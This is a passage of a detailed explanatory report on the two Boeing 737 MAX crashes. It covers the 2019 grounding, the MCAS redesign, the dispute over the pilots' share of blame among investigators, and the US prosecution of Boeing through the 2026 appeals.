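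The checklist might still have worked, since a crew that reduced thrust, trimmed fully and then cut power to the electric trim would probably have landed. The actual crew restored that power, against the FAA's instruction to leave it off. How much of the accident to attribute to them is still disputed. But the FAA's risk estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope. Reminding crews about the switches was a weak basis for that figure, because a crew could use them promptly and still be unable to trim the aircraft.

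The official account also changed. KNKT had addressed its preliminary recommendations to Lion Air, but the Ethiopian investigators addressed theirs to Boeing and to aviation authorities. They asked Boeing to review the flight control system, and regulators to verify that review before letting the aircraft fly again. On the day they published, 4 April 2019, Boeing (2019) acknowledged that a bad AOA input had activated MCAS "as it had during the Lion Air 610 flight". The company had left this link out of its public statement in November 2018.

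### The grounding, 10 to 13 March

Regulators had to decide whether to ground the MAX before they had any of this evidence. Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying it on the day of the crash, and China was among the first countries to ground it. By 12 March, two days after the crash, the European Union, Britain and India had also grounded it, and about half of the world's MAX aircraft were out of service.

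That day the FAA said its review of operating data showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave it no basis for grounding the aircraft. It added that no other authority had provided data that would justify a grounding, according to World of Aviation's *US FAA says no basis to ground Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Boeing cited the FAA's position and said it had no basis for issuing new guidance to airlines.

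The FAA's statement is hard to reconcile with its own November directive, in which it had declared that an unsafe condition was likely to exist across the type. Perhaps the agency meant only that airlines' routine data showed no pattern of trouble. That would be true but not very informative, since a failure that might happen once or twice a year would barely show up in routine data.

On Wednesday 13 March, Canada grounded the aircraft. It cited satellite tracking that showed possible but unproven similarities between the two flights, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. The United States followed within hours. AIN (2019) reported that American, Southwest and United were by then the last airlines flying the type.

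Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, gave his reasons in the order *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Refined satellite data on the flight path and new information from the wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off indicated similarities between the two crashes that raised "the possibility of a shared cause". The order does not say which part of the wreckage this information came from, but it was probably the flaps, because investigators who began examining the site on 12 March found flap screws in the fully retracted position. MCAS works only with the flaps up, so this evidence fitted the Lion Air explanation.

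Boeing recommended suspending the whole fleet "out of an abundance of caution" and to reassure the public, but repeated that it had full confidence in the aircraft, ATW's *FAA grounds MAXs, cites new data and physical evidence* reported. Elwell said the FAA had been "resolute that we would not take action until we had data", according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

A regulator that waits for data avoids grounding an aircraft because of a coincidence, but it also treats continued flight as a choice that needs no evidence. The countries that grounded the aircraft first had no better information about the crash than the FAA did, and differed from it mainly in what they were willing to assume until the information arrived.

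### How much a second crash should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how much the second crash should have changed the view of someone who was unsure what caused the first. It multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

If the first crash was a one-off, meaning that 99 crews in 100 would cope with the same failure, the chance of a similar crash in the next 132 days was about 1.2 per cent, based on the FAA's own assumptions. If the design was dangerous and half of all crews would lose control, it was about 44 per cent.

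Odds after the crash = odds before × (0.44 ÷ 0.012) ≈ odds before × 37

Someone who had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the design was dangerous (odds of 1 to 9) would now put the chance at about 80 per cent (odds of about 37 to 9). The last column of the table uses a milder version of the hypothesis, in which one crew in ten fails and the likelihood ratio is about 9.

| Belief in a dangerous design before the second crash | Afterwards, if "dangerous" means half of crews fail | Afterwards, if it means one in ten fails |
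|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 8% |
| 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 97% | 90% |

The calculation compares only two possibilities at a time, though the true failure rate could lie anywhere between them. It treats the first crash as already reflected in the starting odds, and it assumes that sensors fail independently and at the rate implied by the FAA's estimate. If sensors instead fail as rarely as Boeing's historical record suggests, a second crash becomes much less likely under both hypotheses, but it is still about 50 times as likely under one as under the other.

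How much the second crash changed a person's view of the design depended heavily on how sure they already were that the pilots had caused the first. Someone who was almost certain that the Lion Air crew had failed at a routine task could see the second crash and still think the design was probably acceptable. Boeing's public account and the "one-off" briefing to Congress tended to push people towards that initial certainty.

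The table also assumes that the second crash was known to resemble the first, which had not yet been established on 12 March. If there was a 2 per cent chance of a MAX crashing in those months for some unrelated reason, a crash of unknown cause would have a likelihood ratio of about 14. Someone starting at 10 per cent would then have reached about 60 per cent before seeing any satellite data. The matching flight paths and the wreckage strengthened the case, but most of the shift came from the crash itself.

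A regulator doesn't need to be sure before grounding an aircraft. If half of all crews failed, a fleet of 387 aircraft would have had a crash like these about every six months. Even a 60 per cent chance that this was true meant a far greater risk than any the FAA had accepted in December.

### What investigators could have learned after the first crash

The flight traces and the flap screws were available as evidence only because a second aircraft had crashed, but they mainly showed that the two accidents were alike. The evidence about why crews might fail did not depend on the second crash, and much of it could have been obtained by the end of 2018.

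Boeing could have calculated the force on the trim wheel for any speed and stabilizer position. The Seattle tests took four days and needed a rig and some volunteers. Ethiopian Airlines had access to a MAX simulator before either accident, since the captain of flight 302 had passed a check in one on 1 October 2018. The Lion Air recorder had already shown how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. But someone first had to ask what would happen if a crew cut power to the electric trim while badly out of trim at high speed. The flight of 28 October did not raise that question, because its crew had trimmed by hand successfully for more than an hour.

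A small simulator trial with ordinary crews could have tested the FAA's 1 per cent figure. Suppose 20 airline crews had each faced the malfunction without warning. If one crew in 100 fails to handle it, the chance of two or more of the 20 failing is under 2 per cent. That chance rises to about 60 per cent if one crew in ten fails, and to nearly 100 per cent if half do. Two failed crews would therefore have put the FAA's figure in serious doubt.

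Such a trial would have had weaknesses. Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they would probably have done better than crews on a normal flight, and a bad result would have been more convincing for that reason. Boeing's engineering simulator was also not calibrated for the forces on the MAX's hand wheel, so a trial there would have shown whether crews recognised the problem but not whether they could trim by hand afterwards.

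The NTSB later recommended that the FAA require a similar check. Wherever Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, its safety assessments would have to consider the effect of every alert and indication that might appear at the same time. The Lion Air recorders had already shown several of those alerts.

### The repair that let the aircraft return

The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), airlines first had to carry out the changes in a new airworthiness directive and give their pilots new training. The redesigned MCAS differed from the original in three main ways:

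- **It compares both AOA sensors.** If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS does not operate. The difference was about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flights and as much as 59 on flight 302.
- **It activates once for each high-AOA event.** A false reading that persists can no longer produce a new nose-down movement every time the pilot releases the trim switch.
- **It has limited authority.** It cannot move the stabilizer so far that the pilots are unable to control the aircraft with the column alone.

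The first change, the sensor comparison, would have kept MCAS from acting on either accident flight. The other two cover cases that the comparison might miss, such as two sensors that are wrong in the same way. Flight 302 shows why limiting MCAS to one activation, which Boeing had described to the American Airlines pilots in November 2018, needed the other changes too. A single activation took the stabilizer to 2.1 units, slightly further nose-down than where the first officer could not turn the trim wheel. With the limit, the captain could then have trimmed back electrically without MCAS undoing his work, but only before anyone cut power to the electric trim.

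The FAA also changed who checked the work. From May 2019, a board of FAA chief scientists and outside experts from the US Air Force, NASA and a federal transport research centre reviewed the new software, its safety assessment and the proposed training. According to Elwell, none of them had taken part in the original certification. The agency also kept sole responsibility for issuing an airworthiness certificate to each MAX built since the grounding.

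Boeing originally proposed training pilots on the revised software without a simulator session. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training instead, which the FAA then required before pilots could fly the MAX again.

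## The continuing disagreement over the pilots' share

The FAA required both new software and simulator training before the MAX could fly again, so it never had to decide how much of the two crashes to attribute to the pilots. Others argued about it for years. In April 2019, after Boeing's annual meeting, Muilenburg told reporters that in some cases the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. At a House hearing on 15 May, Sam Graves, a pilot and the senior Republican on the transportation committee, said that US-trained pilots would have handled the emergency. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, also criticized the Ethiopian crew, though he thought the manual should have told pilots more about MCAS. The House Transportation Committee later titled part of its report "The Pilot Response Blame Game".

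People arguing about the pilots' share tend to mix up three questions: whether a better crew could have survived, whether the design should have required such a crew, and what would protect future flights. Muilenburg's remark was accurate about flight 302, whose crew restored the electric trim against instructions. But it bears only on the first question, and Boeing was responsible for what the design required of the crew.

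### The evidence against the crews

On 28 October 2018, a different crew landed the same aircraft, with the same sensor and software, that crashed the next morning as flight 610. This is the simplest evidence that crew performance mattered and that some crews could have saved flight 610. KNKT also found that trainers had already noted weaknesses in both of flight 610's pilots.

The most detailed criticism of flight 302's pilots comes from the comments by France's investigation bureau, the BEA, in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. Much of it concerns the 75 seconds or so before MCAS first activated. When the stick shaker starts, pilots are supposed to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, and lower the nose smoothly, all from memory. Of these steps, the captain only lowered the nose. He then tried three times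 to engage the autopilot, once at about 350 feet, although the airline's policy was to wait until 500.

An airspeed disagreement message most probably appeared five seconds after the shaker started. Pilots are meant to respond to it with another drill, in which they disconnect the same systems, switch off the guidance bars on their displays and, while the flaps are out, set the nose at 10 degrees and the engines at 80 per cent. The engines stayed at about 94 per cent. The BEA found no discussion between the pilots of what was wrong, and thought the first officer was overwhelmed from the moment the shaker started.

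These were real lapses, but a crew that had followed both drills would still have faced an MCAS activation as soon as they raised the flaps. Their lower speed would have helped, but they might still have been unable to turn the trim wheel. In the Addis Ababa simulator, two pilots could not complete one turn of the wheel at 220 knots with the stabilizer about as far out of trim as it was on flight 302.

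Stopping the electric trim too early probably mattered more. The captain left the stabilizer well short of a trimmed position before the first officer cut the power. The crew later restored power, and according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (19 September 2019), the stabilizer moved in response to their last two brief presses of the trim switch. The motor was therefore still working at that speed, and a press of ten seconds or more might have saved the aircraft.

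### Langewiesche on airmanship

In September 2019 a New York Times Magazine article extended the criticism from the two crews to the industry that had trained them. In *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?*, William Langewiesche (2019), a journalist and pilot, accepted that malfunctions had caused the crashes but held that an industry that puts unprepared pilots in the cockpit was "just as guilty". The Independent quoted his central charge, "a textbook failure of airmanship". Airmanship is a pilot's skill and judgement, especially when something unexpected happens. In his view, the crews had failed to recognise a variant of a simple trim runaway, flown too fast at low altitude and neglected to reduce thrust.

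He blamed the way many airlines now produce pilots. He described one pilot's experience as "scripted, bounded by checklists and cockpit mandates and dependent on autopilots", in a passage copied to a pilots' forum under the heading *Boeing Board to Call for Safety Changes After 737 Max Crashes* (2019). He thought this was typical of thousands of new pilots, especially in developing countries where airlines were growing quickly. He also pointed to Indonesia's safety record. *Why two 737-MAX airplanes crashed a year ago* (Braverman, 2019) quoted his figure that the country's rate of fatal flights rose to 15 times the global average from 2003 to 2007, after which the European Union and the United States banned its airlines.

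The BEA's later comments support much of what Langewiesche wrote about flight 302, including the excessive speed and the captain's reliance on the autopilot. His use of the word "simple" is harder to defend, because Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a runaway from continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts of up to ten seconds and stopped whenever the pilot trimmed. Each press of the switch therefore seemed to solve the problem for a few seconds.

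The Indonesian figures are weak evidence about these pilots. They describe a period more than ten years before the crash, the bans had ended by 2018, and they are irrelevant to the Ethiopian crew. Negroni (2019), in *Irony of Pilot Laying Blame On Pilots in Boeing 737 Max Disasters*, accused Langewiesche of "pilot-bashing and Western superiority". That is one aviation writer's opinion, and a harsh one, since poor training is a legitimate subject wherever it occurs. But neither Langewiesche nor Graves could show that American crews would have done better, because only three crews are known to have faced this failure in flight and none worked for a US airline.

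### Sullenberger and the airline unions

Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed a disabled airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, gave the best-known reply. In June 2019 he had testified to Congress alongside leaders of airline unions. Fortune's *Capt. ‘Sully’ Sullenberger Slams Boeing for Inadequate Pilot Training* (2019) reported their shared view that Boeing's biggest mistake was failing to tell anyone about the software so that pilots could train for it. Sullenberger doubted that any US pilot had practised for this malfunction before the crashes.

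He also told the committee that he had tried the emergency in a simulator and that, even knowing what was coming, he could see how a crew might run out of time and altitude. He stressed the startle effect, an involuntary reaction to a sudden shock that briefly makes it hard to think clearly. His account is informative because few pilots have faced a comparable emergency, though one pilot's experience is not enough to estimate how often other crews would fail.

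The unions' complaint about secrecy applies fully to flight 610, whose pilots had no means of knowing that MCAS existed. It applies less well to flight 302, whose crew had Boeing's bulletin and the FAA's directive but lacked practice. Sullenberger's point about training is the stronger criticism in that case, since nobody had required airlines to rehearse the failure in a simulator.

Sullenberger (2019) answered Langewiesche in *Letter to the Editor*, which the New York Times Magazine printed in October. He agreed that pilots must be capable of "absolute mastery" of their aircraft, and that poor training and inexperience were problems worldwide, but wrote that these problems did not excuse the "fatally flawed" design. The two men were closer on the first question than the tone suggests. Langewiesche wanted pilots who could cope with a bad design, while Sullenberger thought that nobody should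 have certified a design that required such pilots. A columnist in Flying, an aviation magazine for which Langewiesche had written, sided with Sullenberger because people's reactions to a cascade of emergencies are unpredictable.

Unpredictable reactions are a reason to train pilots better, as Langewiesche could reply, but manufacturers have to design for the crews that airlines actually employ. Boeing sold the MAX around the world and knew that its pilots would vary in experience.

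### Several alarms at once

The NTSB's September 2019 report provided more systematic evidence on the second question. It examined how Boeing had concluded that pilots would manage an unwanted MCAS activation. Boeing had relied on four assumptions, which were consistent with FAA guidance: that pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it with normal use of the controls, that doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column, and that they would follow the procedures they had memorised.

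Boeing had only partly tested these assumptions in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, so the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. They did not simulate the bad sensor reading that could set MCAS off, and the test pilots therefore had no stick shaker and no messages about airspeed or altitude. Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

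The NTSB found that no crew on the three flights had responded as Boeing assumed, including the crew of 28 October, who landed only after repeated MCAS activations. Their flight is good evidence that pilots could survive the failure, but it contradicts the assumption that they would deal with it promptly.

To explain the difference, the board drew mainly on research about workload and attention, whose effects overlap with startle but last longer. It cited a 2005 NASA report by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, which found that emergencies demand more effort because they are stressful and pilots rarely get to practise for them. Several competing alerts can also exceed a person's mental capacity, so that attention narrows and the pilot responds late or deals with the wrong problem first. The first officer of flight 610, searching for the airspeed checklist while MCAS moved the stabilizer, seems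 to fit this description well.

The FAA had long known about the general problem. In 1996 an FAA team wrote that secondary warnings could make it hard for a crew to find the primary failure. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the available ways of judging it were not "very satisfactory".

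The NTSB also compared the two accidents with Air France flight 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators had concluded that a succession of failure messages did not help the crew identify the cause, which was blocked airspeed probes. Because a major European airline had trained the pilots, this example counts against the idea that only pilots from developing countries struggle with such failures, and it gives some support to Langewiesche's broader complaint.

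The board made seven recommendations, all to the FAA. Two were to make manufacturers revisit any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond promptly and correctly, and consider every alert that might accompany the failure. One of these covered the MAX and the other all other US-certified airliners. A third was to tell foreign regulators about the recommendation on other airliners. Two more were to develop better methods of testing assumptions about pilots and to require manufacturers to use them. The last two were to develop standards for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts appear together, and then to require such systems.

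None of this cleared the pilots. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, said in an NTSB announcement that there was a gap between the assumptions and "the real-world experiences of these crews", but added that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The research explains why competent people might respond badly, but does not show how often they would do so in this emergency.

### Ethiopia's final report and the foreign objections

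The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's final report is dated 23 December 2022, nearly four years after the crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces long extracts from it. The bureau gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, set off by false sensor data, and described the activation as "unrecoverable". The contributing factors it listed all concerned the design of MCAS and what Boeing had failed to assess, explain or teach.

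The NTSB and the BEA agreed that MCAS had played a central part. Both had asked the bureau to examine the crew more closely, and neither was satisfied with the changes it made. The main differences were these:

| | Ethiopian bureau | NTSB | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | MCAS acting on false data | MCAS, and the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust | MCAS, with a part played by the crew's actions and poor coordination |
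| Preparation of the crew | Boeing's training and manuals left out MCAS | The airline failed to prepare crews for the new instructions | The airline sent out the instructions without checking that pilots understood them |
| Damage to the sensor | An electrical or production defect | Impact with a bird or other object | Impact with an object, most likely a bird |

Parts of the Ethiopian report's defence of the crew are persuasive. Boeing's guidelines for stall training had pilots start with the autopilot on and the automatic throttle off, and did not cover a stall warning during departure. The captain's stick shaker and the coloured bands on his speed scale also indicated that he was dangerously slow, while the speed shown beside the bands kept rising. A pilot who believes the aircraft is about to stall has a reason to leave the thrust high. However, the first officer's display was correct,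 and the two pilots never compared their displays.

The bureau also suggested that Boeing's bulletin had encouraged the captain to keep trying the autopilot. The bulletin described a failure "during manual flight only", so he may have thought that engaging the autopilot would stop the problem. He would have been partly right, since MCAS does not run with the autopilot on, but the autopilot would still have been using false data. This explanation is possible, but nothing the captain said on the recording confirms it.

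Its argument about the trim is better. In the runaway stabilizer checklist and in training, pilots used the cutout switches first and then trimmed by hand. After the Lion Air crash, they received a note that they could use electric trim before cutting the power. A crew under pressure would tend to do what they had practised, and the first officer suggested the cutout switches while the captain was still trimming. In simulator sessions after the accident, pilots found it instinctive to keep trimming until the column felt light, but noted that this meant holding the trim switch for much longer than in normal flying.

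The NTSB rejected the bureau's charge that Boeing had not properly answered the airline's questions about MCAS. It cited a reply of 3 December 2018, in which Boeing told Ethiopian Airlines to use the cutout switches "per the existing" procedure. But the quoted sentence does not mention trimming electrically first, the step that the NTSB wanted to name as part of the cause.

Both foreign agencies also criticised the airline. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that Ethiopian Airlines had distributed the instructions through Logipad, an app on pilots' tablets. The BEA objected that this gave the airline no way to know whether its pilots had read and understood them. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, found it "stunning" that the airline had done nothing more, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks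 Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). He also thought Boeing's bulletin should have been clearer and more urgent. Regulators had ordered airlines to pass on the instructions but had not required formal training, so Ethiopian Airlines may have complied fully with the rules.

The NTSB also disputed the transcript of the cockpit recording, saying that the bureau had altered it on its own by leaving out statements that reflected on the crew and adding commentary. One passage is inconsistent with the bureau's analysis. The transcript gives the captain's words just after the second MCAS activation, in translation, as "Do it like this". The analysis quotes him as saying "cut it" at what appears to be the same moment, which would make him the first to call for the cutout switches.

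Under Annex 13, countries that take part in an investigation may ask for their comments to appear with the final report. The Ethiopian bureau instead included links to earlier versions of the NTSB's and BEA's comments, which both agencies had since replaced. The NTSB (2022) published its comments on 27 December, and the BEA followed a week later. Jennifer Homendy, then the NTSB's chair, complained in The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023) that the bureau had not let the board review the final text, which she called "unprecedented".

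Each side had interests at stake. Ethiopian Airlines is state-owned and advised the Ethiopian inquiry, while Boeing advised the American team. The French BEA also wanted the crew's actions in the report, and self-interest is a harder explanation to apply to its position, because France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, and had little reason to protect Boeing. The BEA's position is therefore a good reason to think the Ethiopian account was incomplete.

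### What damaged the sensor

The Ethiopian bureau attributed the sensor's failure to a loss of electrical power to its heater, probably caused by a production defect in the wiring. Boeing had delivered the aircraft in November 2018, and within a month pilots reported odd changes in the altitude and vertical speed readings. There were also three reports of the aircraft rolling while the autopilot was on. Three days before the crash, the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, shut itself down.

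The NTSB and the BEA thought something had struck the vane, most likely a bird. Collins Aerospace, which made the sensor, analyzed the ways it could fail and found no internal fault that matched the flight data. The recorded values did match earlier cases in which a bird had broken off part of a vane. An impact would also explain why the heater failed at almost the same moment, because the heater's wires run into the vane.

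Investigators found no bird remains, and the Ethiopian bureau treated this as evidence against a bird strike. But AeroInside quotes the NTSB as objecting that the search took place eight days after the accident and left out the area around the taxiway the plane was over when the sensor failed. In November 2018, an eagle had destroyed an engine on a Boeing 767 at the same airport, and the Ethiopian bureau's own report on it recommended action against birds.

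The bird strike is the better explanation. The bureau did not connect any of the aircraft's earlier electrical faults to a sudden jump of about 60 degrees in one vane. Collins had an interest in the answer, since it would have been responsible for a defect in the sensor, but its analysis fitted the recorded data, and wind-tunnel tests supported it.

The bureau went further and applied its theory to Lion Air, rejecting the calibration error that KNKT had found. It wrote that the accidents began with production defects, and that MCAS and the lack of training "did not trigger" them, as FlightGlobal also reported. That claim is hard to reconcile with the bureau's own finding on the probable cause. It is also a poor guide to prevention, because wiring defects, bird strikes and calibration errors each need a different remedy, and the original MCAS would have acted on the vane's faulty reading in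 every case.

### How reliable crews would have had to be

The FAA's December 2018 forecast implied a crash rate about 35 times what certification standards allow, even if 99 crews in 100 coped with a sensor failure. With the same number of sensor failures, the fleet would have met the standard only if no more than about one crew in 3,500 failed to cope.

That requirement depends heavily on how often sensors fail. At the much lower rate implied by Boeing's record of earlier 737s, a fleet in which one crew in 100 failed would have come close to meeting the standard. The calculation is rough, but even at that rate, 99 crews in 100 would have had to succeed in an emergency that most had never practised. Better airmanship would have improved the odds for any particular flight, but it was a great deal to rely on across thousands of aircraft.

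The redesign removed most of this burden by making MCAS compare the two sensors. A damaged vane can still cause a false stall warning and wrong airspeed readings, and the crew of flight 302 had trouble with these effects before MCAS activated. This is the best argument for the BEA's position, and it holds even if Boeing deserves nearly all the blame. The BEA wrote that studying the crew's performance would yield safety lessons beyond MCAS.

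Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at MIT whose sister died on flight 302, worried that such lessons would lead the public to conclude the pilots "just didn't know what they were doing", as he told the Seattle Times in the article that AviationPros republished. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, worried instead that leaving out the crew meant losing safety lessons. Boeing's and the FAA's statements in 2018 and 2019 had given de Luis good reason to worry, but the remedy he feared losing, a design that did not depend on one sensor, was already in service by the time he spoke. Work on pilot training and manual flying was slower. The United States had called for an international panel on these subjects after the crashes, and according to Aviation Week it had been meeting regularly since early 2021.

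## How courts and prosecutors assigned responsibility

No jury considered how much the pilots were to blame for the two crashes. US prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving one FAA office about pilot training, and a jury acquitted the only employee they charged. In the civil cases over flight 302, Boeing accepted liability, so jurors decided only how much it should pay. One judge ruled on what caused the crashes, but only to decide whether the victims' families had rights in the criminal case. Boeing's settlement with the SEC and the shareholder suit in Delaware concerned investors, and neither required a finding on why the aircraft crashed.

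### The agreement of January 2021

On 7 January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The same day, it agreed to drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions for three years. In the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing admitted the facts and promised not to dispute them if the case went ahead.

The charge concerned the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG), which decides how much training pilots need before they fly a new version of an aircraft. A separate part of the FAA decides whether the design is airworthy. The AEG grades training from Level A to Level E. Pilots can complete Level B on a tablet in a few hours, but Level D generally requires a full-flight simulator. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B training, which would make the plane cheaper for airlines that already flew the 737 NG.

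In June 2015 Boeing told the AEG that MCAS could operate only in a sharp, high-speed turn that airline pilots would not normally fly. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including the speeds around take-off and landing. It told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness about the change, but not the AEG.

In November 2016 the MAX's chief technical pilot noticed what he took to be MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. Prosecutors dated the conspiracy from that month, when both men knew the AEG had the wrong information and did not correct it. A week later, and again in January 2017, the chief technical pilot asked the AEG to delete MCAS from its training report because it operated outside normal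 flight.

Prosecutors did not charge Boeing over the reliance on one sensor, the safety assessment or its public statements. They wrote that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it, and gave this as one reason for not appointing an independent monitor.

Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty equalled Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. It was the lowest fine in the recommended range, and the number of deaths was not a factor in the calculation.

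### The Forkner trial

Prosecutors then charged the former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner. He went on trial in Fort Worth in March 2022 on four counts of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The Seattle Times covered the trial in an article that AviationPros republished as *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*. Despite being called a pilot, Forkner flew only simulators. His job was to make sure they behaved like the aircraft and to recommend to the FAA what pilots should learn.

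The main question at trial was whether Forkner had known that MCAS could operate at low speed. David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that Forkner called him after the simulator session and that Loffing confirmed the change. Stacey Klein, Forkner's contact at the FAA, testified that Forkner had lied. She said he never told her about the change and repeatedly said that pilots would not encounter MCAS.

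The defence answered that no email, text or memo recorded the call with Loffing. It also showed that Boeing's engineering department had kept sending Forkner's group a document that did not include the change. Its only witness, a Boeing test pilot, said the simulator's unexpected behaviour had been a fault in the simulator, which Forkner had reported.

The jury took less than two hours to acquit Mark Forkner, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release announcing the charges, *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, now carries a note of the verdict, dated 23 March 2022.

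Forkner's acquittal means that prosecutors failed to prove the charges beyond reasonable doubt, not that the AEG had accurate information. But the verdict is in tension with the 2021 agreement, in which Boeing admitted that Forkner knowingly deceived the FAA. Boeing had good reasons to accept that account whether or not it could be proved in court, because the agreement avoided a trial and cleared its senior managers. Its admission is therefore weaker evidence about Forkner than it first appears.

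### A ruling on what caused the crashes

In December 2021 relatives of the victims challenged the agreement because the Department of Justice had negotiated it without consulting them. US law gives crime victims a right to be consulted, but only if the crime "directly and proximately" harmed them. The families therefore had to show that Boeing's fraud had caused the crashes.

The department opposed them. Its prosecutors, who had charged Boeing with fraud, argued that the fraud had not caused the deaths. For flight 610, they pointed to the faulty sensor and unresolved maintenance problems, which Boeing had also stressed in November 2018. For flight 302, they argued that after the first crash "the entire aviation community now knew about MCAS".

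Judge Reed O'Connor rejected both arguments in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2022), issued on 21 October. He reasoned that if the AEG had known the truth, it would have required Level D training, foreign regulators would have followed the FAA, and the pilots of both flights would have learned to handle MCAS and landed safely. He accepted that the sensor error might also have been a cause, but held that an event can have several causes. This reasoning is close to KNKT's idea of a contributing factor.

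O'Connor applied the civil standard of proof (more likely than not) and found that 346 people would not have died in the crashes without Boeing's conspiracy. His finding concerns what Boeing concealed about training and does not settle whether Boeing should have built MCAS to rely on one sensor.

The reasoning is also weaker for the second crash than for the first. O'Connor relied on expert testimony that trained pilots could have quickly saved both aircraft with the cutout switches, which neither Boeing nor the department contradicted. But the crew of flight 302 used the switches and still crashed, though simulator training might have taught them to trim electrically before using them.

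O'Connor also inferred that the FAA still lacked important information between the crashes, because Boeing employees had continued to mislead it about what they had known. But the FAA has said it believed it was fully informed in November 2018, and it did not require simulator training then either. That decision therefore probably contributed to the second crash too. O'Connor did not have to consider this possibility once he had found that the fraud was one of the causes.

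### From breach to dismissal

The ruling gave the victims' families standing but did not undo the Justice Department's deferred prosecution agreement with Boeing. In February 2023 Judge Reed O'Connor found that the department had violated the families' right to be consulted, through legal error rather than bad faith, and that he had no authority to change the agreement's terms. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, rejected the families' challenge as premature that December.

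On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. According to the case history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department told the court on 14 May that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud across the company. This finding concerned compliance and did not address the cause of the two crashes.

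In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original conspiracy charge, which the U.S. Department of Justice called the "most serious readily provable offense". Boeing would have paid a second fine of at least $243 million, spent at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accepted an independent monitor for three years. At a hearing on 11 October, the families' lawyer Paul Cassell objected that the deal "pins the blame on some midlevel test pilots" for a conspiracy that went to the top of the company. A government lawyer replied that the deal contained the best set of facts prosecutors could prove at trial, according to *DOJ Tells Judge Boeing Plea Is 'The Best The Gov't Could Do'* (Marfin, 2024). Judge O'Connor was particularly interested in a clause on diversity in choosing the monitor. He rejected the deal on 5 December 2024.

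In March 2025 the court ordered a trial, but it was never held. On 29 May the U.S. Department of Justice and Boeing signed the *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), under which prosecutors would ask the court to dismiss the charge. Boeing again admitted the conspiracy. It agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. These sums total about $1.1 billion, the figure news reports usually give for the deal. A consultant hired by Boeing replaced the independent monitor.

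Judge O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He wrote that he could not refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with the government (FlightGlobal). He also objected that Boeing would now repair a dangerous culture with "a consultant of its own choosing" (Cassell, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Boeing said it would honour the agreement and continue its work on safety (Fortune, 2025).

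The families appealed again and lost on 31 March 2026. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because the agreement no longer bound anyone. It also found that the department had consulted the families properly about the 2025 agreement, and that victims' rights law gave the court no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. Cassell complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had first called the families' challenge too early and now called it too late. Curley (2026) reported on 26 May, in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, that the Fifth Circuit had also refused to rehear the case. The department can still revive the charge if Boeing breaches the 2025 agreement.

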